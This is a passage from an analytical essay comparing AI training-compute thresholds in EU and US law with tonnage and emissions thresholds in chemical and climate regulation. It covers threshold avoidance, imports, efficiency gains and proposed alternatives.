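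Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. If they are right, more data will become available. They note that their forecast doesn't account for the possibility that the rules could make developers less willing to release models above the thresholds.

The leading laboratories seem unlikely to stay below a threshold deliberately. Their models now take roughly 10^27 operations, and a developer that wants to compete with them can't stop at a tenth of that to avoid a transparency report. Avoidance is more plausible for a medium-sized company selling in Europe, which might need about 10^25 operations and would take on much heavier duties by exceeding that amount.

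Such a company might not have to shrink its training run, because the Commission allows a 30% margin of error in estimates of compute. If one reasonable method gives 9.6 × 10^24 and another gives 1.1 × 10^25, the developer has the same reason to prefer the lower figure as a contractor in Massachusetts has to score a spill leniently. Regulators should probably worry more about developers choosing the lower estimate than about smaller training runs, because a developer gives up nothing by choosing it.

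The EU can detect developers staying just below a threshold more easily than the American states can. Developers must already keep technical documentation for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, and the AI Office can request it, so the office could examine the figures for models on both sides of 10^25. The states have no equivalent source of information about models below 10^26.

Air regulators single out synthetic minor sources at 80% or more of a threshold, and EPA expects states to inspect each of them fully at least every five years. Under the 2020 rule, a plant that newly relies on a cap must also keep the records supporting its status for as long as it relies on the cap. A state could similarly require any developer whose model took more than 8 × 10^25 operations to keep its calculations and training logs, without imposing any of the other duties. An inspector could then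 check the few models just below 10^26 and see how the developer had counted operations.

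## Imports, finished articles and activity abroad

A company can also escape a threshold by moving an activity to a place the threshold doesn't cover, or by changing the activity's form, which economists call leakage. It can build its next factory in a country with weaker rules, or it can import a chemical inside a finished product, which often brings much lighter regulatory obligations than importing the same chemical in a drum.

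### Chemicals inside finished products

Under REACH, an object is an article if its shape, surface or design matters more to its function than its chemical composition. A bicycle is an article, but paint sold to repair it is not.

A company that imports 40 tonnes a year of a plasticiser, an oily liquid that softens plastic, must register it and provide the toxicity tests for the 10 to 100 tonne band and a chemical safety report. If the same 40 tonnes arrive inside vinyl flooring, Article 7 of the EU regulation requires registration only if the flooring is meant to release the plasticiser, as a scented toy is meant to release perfume. Flooring may slowly lose its plasticiser, but nobody intends it to, so the importer doesn't have to register.

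Article 7 sets a lighter duty for substances on the official list of substances of very high concern, which includes carcinogens and persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic chemicals. An importer must notify ECHA if its articles contain more than one tonne of such a substance a year, at a concentration above 0.1% by weight. The importer must report the substance's identity, hazard class, use and tonnage range, but does not have to run new tests.

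The importer is exempt from this duty if it can rule out exposure during normal use and disposal, or if someone has already registered the substance for that use. The second exception probably covers many common plasticisers, which EU manufacturers have registered for use in soft plastics. ECHA can still demand a full registration if it suspects that a substance escapes from articles and poses a risk.

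### The plasticiser in a bicycle's grips

REACH didn't specify how to apply the 0.1% limit to a product with many parts. In 2011 the Commission and ECHA told companies to calculate the percentage over the whole product. Five member states and Norway disagreed. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, illustrates the dispute with a bicycle in *EU Court ruled for stricter interpretation of REACH chemicals regulation*. The saddle or handle might exceed the limit even when the whole bicycle does not.

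Suppose a 15-kilogram bicycle has two grips of 30 grams each, and a listed plasticiser makes up 20% of each grip. The bicycle contains 12 grams of it. The two readings give

whole bicycle: 12 ÷ 15,000 = 0.08%

each grip: 6 ÷ 30 = 20%.

Under the Commission's reading, the importer of the bicycle had nothing to notify, but a company that imported the grips loose was 200 times over the limit. Fitting the grips to a bicycle before shipping therefore removed the duty to notify, although cyclists would touch the same plastic either way.

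French retailers challenged their government's stricter reading in a case (C-106/14) that reached the EU's highest court. The court's ruling of 10 September 2015 applies the limit to each component (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Articles incorporated as components of a complex product must be notified*, 2015). Anyone who imports a bicycle also counts as the importer of its grips. An EU bicycle maker that buys grips from another EU firm does not have to notify them, because the grip maker has that duty.

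The judges accepted that importers may struggle to get information from foreign suppliers but held that the duty still applies. Inside Energy & Environment's *EU Court of Justice Decides on Complex Articles Under REACH* (2015) observes that the judges gave little weight to proportionality and international trade. The criticism is fair for a product with thousands of parts, but under the earlier reading importers could avoid the duty by attaching a hazardous part to something heavy.

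The ruling left the one-tonne condition in place. At 12 grams of the plasticiser per bicycle, an importer exceeds one tonne only if it imports more than about 83,000 bicycles a year. An importer of 50,000 bicycles brings in 600 kilograms and doesn't have to notify ECHA. It must still name the substance to its business customers, and to any consumer who asks, because that duty has no minimum tonnage.

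### Where importers need no permission

REACH also requires companies to get permission, called authorisation, for particular uses of some substances of very high concern after a set date. A grip maker in Italy needs authorisation to put such a substance into its plastic, but a company that imports finished grips containing it doesn't, because the manufacturer used the substance outside the EU.

This gap lasted more than five years for DEHP, a plasticiser once common in soft vinyl. EU manufacturers needed authorisation to use it from February 2015, but a separate restriction banning DEHP above 0.1% in most consumer articles, including imported ones, did not apply until July 2020. In the meantime, the law was stricter on European factories than on their foreign competitors, and consumers could still buy products containing DEHP. REACH requires ECHA to consider such a restriction once the authorisation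 date has passed, but preparing one takes years.

The gap is wider in US law. Under TSCA, the main US chemicals law, a company that imports a new chemical in a drum must normally file a premanufacture notice, but a company that imports it as part of an article does not have to. EPA can extend its rules on significant new uses of a chemical to articles, but since 2016 it must first find that people's potential exposure to the chemical through the article justifies doing so.

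EPA can also restrict articles directly, but importers that have been exempt may not know what their products contain. In January 2021 the agency banned most uses of the flame retardant PIP (3:1), including in articles, with about two months' notice. Electronics companies then found it in cables and components throughout their supply chains, and EPA postponed the ban on many articles by more than three years. An exemption for articles gives importers little reason to keep the records regulators would need to end the exemption.

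### Do strict rules drive companies abroad?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from the US Clean Air Act. Since the early 1970s, EPA has classified each county every year by whether its air meets national standards. Polluting plants in counties that fail face much stricter rules, so two companies in the same industry can have different duties depending on where their plants are.

Hanna (2006), in *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI*, used these differences to study 2,235 American multinationals between 1966 and 1999. She calculated what share of each company's American plants in an industry faced the strict rules, then tested whether its foreign production in that industry grew as the share rose. Her method controlled for industry-wide shocks, such as an oil crisis, and company-wide changes, such as new management.

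Regulation increased the companies' foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The increase in assets equalled about 0.6% of multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. The companies did not favour developing countries, where environmental laws are usually weaker, when expanding abroad.

These figures could be too low or too high as a guide to other laws. A company could escape the strict rules by moving to a cleaner American county, so a uniform national rule might have sent more production abroad. But the study left out companies that never produced abroad, so the average effect across all companies was probably smaller. The estimates would also be wrong if something other than regulation affected polluting plants differently in the counties that failed the standards.

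Most earlier studies had found no robust evidence of relocation, and two that Hanna cites found that foreign investors tended to choose places with strict rules. One explanation is that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs are often the hardest to move. A cement works, for example, needs to be near its limestone and its customers. Hanna argued that many of the earlier studies measured regulation too crudely or lacked a good comparison group. Her own results suggest that strict rules cause some investment to move, but not large-scale relocation.

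### A border threshold chosen by coverage

The EU now tries to prevent leakage with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). Importers must buy certificates for the greenhouse gases emitted in making certain basic goods, such as steel and cement. Without the charge, a steelmaker could avoid paying for its emissions by producing outside the EU and selling inside it.

The original rules exempted only consignments worth up to €150. The Commission had expected about 20,000 importers, but customs data showed about 200,000. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) put the cost of compliance at €5,440 to €6,900 a year for a small importer using standard emission figures. The median small importer bought about €1,600 worth of goods covered by the rules.

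The Commission therefore chose a new threshold by working backwards from the emissions it wanted to cover. It multiplied each importer's tonnage of each product by a standard figure for emissions per tonne and added up the results. For each possible threshold, it then calculated

share covered = emissions of importers above the threshold ÷ emissions of all importers.

| Yearly threshold per importer | Importers exempt | Importers still covered | Emissions exempt |
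|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | 83% | 34,000 | 0.19% |
| 50 tonnes | 91% | 18,000 | 0.73% |
| 70 tonnes | 92% | 16,000 | 0.94% |
| 150 tonnes | 94.5% | 11,000 | 1.62% |
| 500 tonnes | 97% | 6,000 | 3.57% |

The Commission aimed to cover at least 99% of emissions, with a margin of 0.25 percentage points in case trade changed. A threshold of 70 tonnes would have covered 99% but without the full margin, so the Commission chose 50 tonnes. It expected this to save importers about €1.1 billion a year and cost roughly €20 million in lost revenue.

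The Commission considered setting the threshold in tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would have tracked the harm more closely. It chose weight because small importers rarely know the emissions behind their goods but already give the weight on customs forms. It estimated that fewer than 100 importers would lose their exemption as a result. It also rejected a limit on each consignment, since companies could split their shipments and large importers would benefit too.

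*Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* put the 50-tonne threshold into law from January 2026. The threshold applies to the combined weight of iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers and cement, but not to electricity or hydrogen. An importer that exceeds it owes certificates for everything it imported that year, including the first 50 tonnes. This gives a company importing 60 tonnes a reason to split its purchases between two subsidiaries. Authorities must therefore disregard any arrangement that has no valid commercial reason and was made largely to stay below the threshold. They also receive a list of importers above 90% of the threshold. REACH, which counts each legal entity's tonnage separately, has no such list.

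Every year the Commission must repeat the calculation with new trade data and change the threshold if the result differs from it by more than 15 tonnes. Πιτσιλλούδης (2026), in *Κάτω από το όριο του 1% οι εκπομπές που εξαιρούνται*, reports for the Cyprus News Agency that the exempt share had reached 0.87% by September 2026. The formula would now probably give about 40 tonnes, which is too close to the current threshold to require a change.

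A published target also makes requests for relief easier to judge. Assofermet, which represents Italian steel traders, wants the exemption threshold raised to 500 tonnes (Silva, 2026, *Assofermet calls on EU to raise CBAM exemption threshold to 500 mt*). On the Commission's original data, that would exempt more than 3% of emissions, while the target permits only 1%.

A foreign manufacturer can also avoid the charge by shipping finished goods made of steel instead of the steel itself. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission proposed extending the charge to 180 categories of such goods. Silva (2026), in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, reports that negotiators have provisionally agreed to cover 417 products from January 2028.

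Legislators could choose a compute threshold in a similar way. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, the largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Models within a factor of ten of it accounted for about 90% of all training compute, and models within a factor of 100 for about 99%. Today's largest models take roughly 10^27 operations, so if the pattern still holds, a threshold of 10^26 would cover about 90% of training compute and one of 10^25 about 99%. The dispute over which threshold to use would then be partly about how much compute to cover, which a regulator could review every year.

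The method would be weaker for AI because the Commission added up emissions, the harm itself, while training compute is only a proxy for harm. Customs authorities also record every shipment of steel, whereas many compute figures are outsiders' estimates.

### Models trained or used abroad

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, so a developer that still sells to Europeans can't avoid them by training the model abroad. Offering a model through an API counts as placing it on the market, even if the model stays on a server in another country. REACH puts the duty on the importer, but a customer in Lyon who sends a question to a server in Oregon imports nothing that customs could inspect. The AI Act instead makes the foreign developer responsible and normally requires it to appoint a representative in the EU, which is optional for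 foreign manufacturers under REACH.

The American state laws place their duties on the developer, so the duties still apply when it trains a model overseas. California's SB 53 doesn't limit its definition of a frontier developer to companies based in the state. But California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets or business in the United States.

A model built into a product is the closest counterpart to the plasticiser in the grips. Suppose a company sells accounting software in Europe that contains another developer's model. If that developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the Commission's guidelines treat the software company as the model's provider. This resembles the 2015 ruling on components and creates the same practical problem, because the software company would need to know how the developer trained the model, and the developer would have little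 reason to tell it.

Some developers already exclude Europe in part. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of models released in 2025, withholds rights to the multimodal models from companies based in the EU but lets Europeans use products that contain them. It is unclear whether such a partial exclusion would make the product's seller responsible for the model. Enforcement would also be harder than for chemicals, because a laboratory can measure the plasticiser in a grip, but an inspector may not be able to tell which model a program uses.

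The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have no close chemical counterpart. When the EU bans a plasticiser, the remaining stock eventually runs out. The AI Office could fine a foreign developer or order it to withdraw a model, but people who had already downloaded it could keep and copy it.

Relocation may be a smaller problem for AI than for factories, because the main compute laws don't depend on where training happens. To avoid the EU's rules, a developer has to give up European customers, which costs far more than renting chips in another country. Rules for data centres are easier to escape, because a developer can avoid Texas's 75-megawatt threshold by building elsewhere and still serve customers in Texas. A cement works that moves away, by contrast, has to pay to ship its cement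 back.

Models that stay inside a company are harder to cover. The EU's rules generally don't apply to a model that its developer uses only internally, even if it took 10^27 operations to train. Similarly, REACH doesn't cover a solvent that a foreign factory uses up in making a shirt. That exclusion usually makes sense because most of the exposure happens near the factory, but someone could use an internal model to attack computers anywhere in the world. California's law handles internal use better by requiring large frontier developers to assess its catastrophic risks. The EU could add a similar duty for models trained or run on its territory. As Kumar and Manning point out, neither EU nor American rules would apply to a model trained and made available only in another jurisdiction, such as China. Covering those models would require an agreement between governments.

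## Whether a unit of compute carries a stable hazard

A tonnage threshold for a chemical assumes that a tonne is as harmful this year as last year, that more of the chemical does more harm, and that the amount a company handles gives some idea of how much can reach people. Nanoforms and persistent chemicals caused problems for regulators because they violate one of these assumptions. All three hold less well for training compute, and people disagree about whether that makes compute thresholds useless or merely crude.

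### Training compute is an input

A tonne of solvent can itself hurt people, whereas training compute is a resource a developer used to make a model. A closer chemical counterpart would be the electricity a laboratory used while developing a new pesticide. High electricity use suggests a serious project, but any harm to people exposed to the pesticide would come from the pesticide itself.

Training compute is a poor guide to exposure because it doesn't limit how many people use a model. The number of copies that can run at once depends on the supply of chips for running models, which grows at its own rate. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

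More compute generally makes a model more capable, but not in proportion, whereas ten times as much solvent can put ten times as much vapour in the air. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models to a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 points on average, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Danger may not rise in proportion to the capability score either, because a small improvement could matter a great deal if it lets a model complete the last step of a cyberattack.

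Two models with the same compute can also have very different safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which fell below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. US government testers had found them far easier to hijack, or to prompt into breaking their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How fast training methods improve

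The biggest difference from chemicals is that developers keep finding better training methods. If methods become g times as efficient every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in

ln 10 ÷ ln g years.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of g = 3. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 2.1 years (2.303 ÷ 1.099). Other estimates give quite different answers. The last column of the table applies each rate to the 38 months since President Biden signed his executive order.

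| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Compute needed in December 2026 to match 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Estimates cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* | 2.5 years | 5 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 2.1 years | 3 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 3 × 10^23 |
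| 10-fold | Rumours from AI companies | 1 year | 7 × 10^22 |

Ho and colleagues reached their sixfold figure by first using the Llama families to estimate the effect of compute alone. They then removed that effect from the scores of leading models, excluding models distilled from larger ones, and found that the remainder rose by about 0.30 points a year. A year of better methods therefore raised scores about three-quarters as much as a tenfold increase in compute would.

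The weak part is the estimated effect of compute, which is based on only 12 models. The first two Llama families imply gains of four- to fivefold a year, and the third implies about twentyfold. The full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to fiftyfold. At fiftyfold, a regulator would have to cut the threshold by a factor of ten every seven months to keep covering the same capabilities.

Davidson (2026) tries to explain the tenfold figure, which is a rumour, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* He guesses that companies calculate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match their new model's performance. Since the new model usually also used more compute, the result includes savings that appear only in larger runs. A regulator would learn more from running the new methods at last year's scale, because the worry is what a developer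 can now do with less compute.

Some methods save more compute as training runs grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Even after they included other improvements from the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

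Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help at large scale. The main one was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better level. These experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

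A gram of a chemical such as benzene is equally toxic whether it comes from a flask or a tanker, but the value of a training method can depend on the size of the run. This is partly reassuring, because someone with a small budget may gain much less from new methods than a leading laboratory does. It also means that the lowest figures in the table are probably too low, since they are based on the assumption that savings in large runs carry over to small ones.

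*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* offers further evidence against rapid drift. It uses thousands of public models to estimate the best performance that developers can reliably reach at each compute budget. This limit has stayed stable for most tasks, except mathematical reasoning. Most public models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may explain part of the difference from Ho and colleagues' findings.

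But a training run that uses little compute can still produce a capable model. In September 2026 Magic, a start-up that builds coding agents, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, as described in its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). The run cost about $0.5 million and took about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly half as many as GPT-3. The saving varied by test, from 45-fold on research papers and 48-fold on private code to 127-fold on mathematics problems.

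Progress may also have sped up in 2026. OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, measured on its own code before reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Loss depends on compute as well as methods, so the data don't show how much of the change came from efficiency. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that progress on measures of capability did not speed up as much.

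A regulator therefore can't look up the potency of compute the way a toxicologist can look up a toxicity factor for a dioxin. Threefold a year is a reasonable working figure for its growth, but a rule that depended on that figure would need a wide margin for error.

### Compute spent when a model is used

A trained model can also become more capable if it computes for longer on each problem. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were assuming better models would come from larger training runs just as companies were turning to "reasoning" at the time of use. The compute thresholds now in force still count only the compute used to make the model.

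Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 500 billion parameters that writes a 1,000-token answer uses about 10^15 operations. If the same model works through 10 million tokens on a hard problem, it uses 10^19 operations, 10,000 times as many, with no change in its training compute.

This drift is separate from better training methods because it affects models that developers have already trained and regulators have already classified. A customer can get more out of an old model when chips become cheaper or the software for directing it improves. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 this year would cost about $77 next year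 and $6 the year after. Some of the fall probably comes from newer models, but it still means more people can afford to use abilities that once took a large budget.

Adding this compute to the legal total would be hard, because a developer doesn't know in advance how long its customers will run the model. Toxicologists deal with a similar problem by testing a chemical at several doses. Evaluators could likewise test a model at several levels of compute and report what it can do at each. If the results were still improving at the highest level, the regulator would know that customers could get more out of the model by using more compute.

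### How much compute the leading models take

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some of them far fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms.

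If he is right, California's law does not require a transparency report for most of the year's Claude models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, had described the opposite risk, that more models would cross the threshold as computing became cheaper.

"Most" in McCandlish's statement could include many small models, and he gave no total for any one of them and published no counting method. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. It is unclear whether the figure also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train a larger model from which Anthropic distilled a smaller one. Counting either could push a model over 10^26. A commenter on the post observed that the strongest Claude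 models, Fable and Mythos, could have taken more than 10^26 without contradicting McCandlish.

David Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 for leading models is even harder to check, because EconoTimes gives no basis for it. The two statements are compatible if Sacks meant the largest runs at any laboratory and McCandlish meant most of one company's releases. In that case, models near the frontier can differ more than tenfold in training compute, which would be a large variation in hazard per operation within a single year, not counting any drift over time.

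It also affects the estimate that a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover about 90% of training compute, which assumed that the largest run used 10^27. If the largest run used only 3 × 10^26, the threshold would cover only models within a factor of about three of the largest, and therefore a smaller share of compute.

Outside estimates can't settle the matter. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, with data from mid-2025. It puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. It labels its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a range that extends down to 5 × 10^25.

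When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. It will also tend to overestimate compute for unusually efficient developers, which McCandlish says happened to Anthropic. Because the estimates are derived from measures of capability, researchers can't use them to test how well compute predicts capability.

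### Forecasts and counts

In 2025 two groups forecast how many models would exceed the legal thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* assumes that the largest training run will keep growing 4.6-fold a year and that the other runs will be spread out below it roughly as they have been in the past. Kumar and Manning also extrapolated from past trends. The table gives each forecast's range in brackets.

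| | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI count, mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Epoch AI forecast, 2026 | Not given | About 10 |
| Epoch AI forecast, start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning forecast, end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI forecast, start of 2030 | Not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

So far, the forecasts for 10^26 appear to have been too high. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment said that "only a few" models were above that threshold. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below it, the total at the start of 2027 may be nearer 10 than 30, though other developers could make up the difference. The count for 10^25 is also uncertain, because Epoch AI listed another 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but couldn't rule out.

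The numbers also depend on what counts as a model. Epoch AI's forecast counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because R1 came from further training of V3. It also includes only notable models. In May 2025, 156 of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP qualified.

Because models have kept improving, a low count of models above 10^26 suggests that more of the capable ones are falling below the threshold. This reduces paperwork but is bad for safety. If developers had stopped making stronger models, a low count would be consistent with the threshold working as intended.

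A regulator could keep the number of covered models steady by tying the threshold to the largest training run. In Epoch AI's data, a median of three notable models a year since 2010 have used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and its central forecast for 2030 is 11. But if the largest runs grow fourfold a year, this threshold has to rise fourfold a year too, while one that tracks a fixed capability has to fall to a third of its level each year if methods improve at the working rate. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^26 would be 1.6 × 10^27 if it followed the largest run and 1.1 × 10^25 if it tracked a fixed capability. Legislators therefore can't use a single number to keep both the list of companies short and the standard of danger fixed.

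### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses, as do Pistillo and co-authors in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, because they want to use compute only as a first filter before tests. A filter doesn't have to measure danger accurately, as long as dangerous models are much more common above the threshold than below it and the burden of using it is tolerable.

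Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 newsletter article, argues that without a compute threshold, regulators would have to demand expensive safety tests of every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose little risk. Large companies could afford these tests, but many start-ups could not. The number of users is a worse filter because nobody knows it until after release, which is too late for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

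This argument may hold even as training methods improve. A laboratory with the newest methods and 10^26 operations should normally get a stronger model than one with the same methods and 10^24, and the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that large runs may benefit more from some of those methods. New dangers should then appear first in the largest models, where evaluators could find them before smaller developers caught up. Legislators could lower the threshold if the evaluators found something serious, or raise it if they found nothing.

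This depends on the strongest models also being the ones with the most compute. Transformer observed in 2024 that this had consistently been true of leading language models. McCandlish's statement weakens the case for keeping the threshold at 10^26, since some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were apparently below it. It weakens the case for 10^25 less, unless those models were below that threshold too. McCandlish still considers compute an important basis for AI development, but he wants regulators to look as well at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

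### What the critics would use instead

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known academic case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss the risks it is meant to catch. She preferred thresholds that adjust as models change, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

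Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, argued that a compute threshold will eventually cover much of the industry if legislators leave it alone, but that if they raise it to follow the frontier, smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities with less compute and no oversight. He also pointed to Sakana AI, a Japanese company that merged existing open models into one that outperformed all of them. Merging takes very little new compute.

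A revenue test eases the second half of the dilemma by sparing small companies the heaviest duties. The first half is harder to answer and gets worse as methods improve. But Ball was willing to keep reporting requirements at the compute levels of frontier models, so he and the defenders disagree mostly about which duties should apply once a model crosses the threshold. The measure can be wrong by a factor of ten, which is a reason to keep those duties light, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

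In 2025 Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, proposed regulating companies by their spending on AI research and development instead of models by their training compute. If Anthropic can train strong models with little compute because it has spent heavily on research, its research budget is a better sign of its position than the size of any one training run. A company also can't reduce its measured spending by splitting its work between several models.

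However, a small company that finds a much better method, or builds on someone else's open model, might spend too little to meet a spending threshold. Transformer objects that spending correlates less closely with a model's performance than compute does, but this objection concerns spending on one model, not a company's whole research budget. Spending looks like a good test for deciding which companies need a safety framework and regular inspections, but it would be a poor way to find a dangerous model made by a small firm.

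Other proposals use measures of capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not account for reinforcement learning.

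Kaplan's figures, as Radar Digital reports them, show that pretraining loss does not fully track capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measured loss on different data and ran the capability tests under different conditions, so small differences mean little. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety risks of its own. Nvidia responded similarly to the export rules, giving up the feature that the rule measured and keeping the rest.

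Anthropic would instead test a finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, and measure how much AI contributes to developing its successors. Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories. This approach comes much closer to measuring hazard than any count of operations. But which laboratories must admit the evaluators would probably still depend on compute or spending.

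### Does the weakness of tonnage help the defence?

The Toxics Release Inventory gives defenders of compute thresholds some support, because it has been useful even though quantity is a poor guide to a chemical's potency. EPA's toxicity weights for the listed chemicals range from 0.02 to 1.4 billion, yet most of these chemicals share one threshold of 25,000 pounds. That range is far wider than the change in compute, where even a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency since October 2023 would have changed potency by a factor of only about 1,500. Uneven potency alone is therefore not a good reason to give up on compute thresholds as a filter.

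However, the differences between chemicals don't change from year to year. Mercury has not become more toxic since EPA cut its threshold to 10 pounds. A correction to a compute threshold starts going out of date immediately. If legislators cut the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in January 2027 and methods improved threefold a year, then by early 2029 a developer could stay just below the new threshold and still train a model that would have taken 10^26 operations in January 2027.

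Test results also stay useful longer for chemicals than for AI models. A cancer study of benzene from the 1980s is still informative about benzene made today, and every company that registers the substance can share it. A test of one model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 reveals little about a different model trained with the same amount in 2026. Chemical regulators therefore gradually learn how potent substances are, while AI regulators need new tests as new models appear.

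The inventory also starts from a list of chemicals that Congress or EPA already considered toxic. Quantity only determines which sites must report them, whereas a compute threshold also has to identify which models are dangerous. REACH is a closer precedent because it covers substances that nobody has studied, but the amount of an untested substance that a company makes still limits how much of it people can be exposed to.

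The chemical precedent therefore supports the argument by defenders of compute thresholds that a crude number can decide whom to examine first, but it gives no reason to keep that number unchanged.
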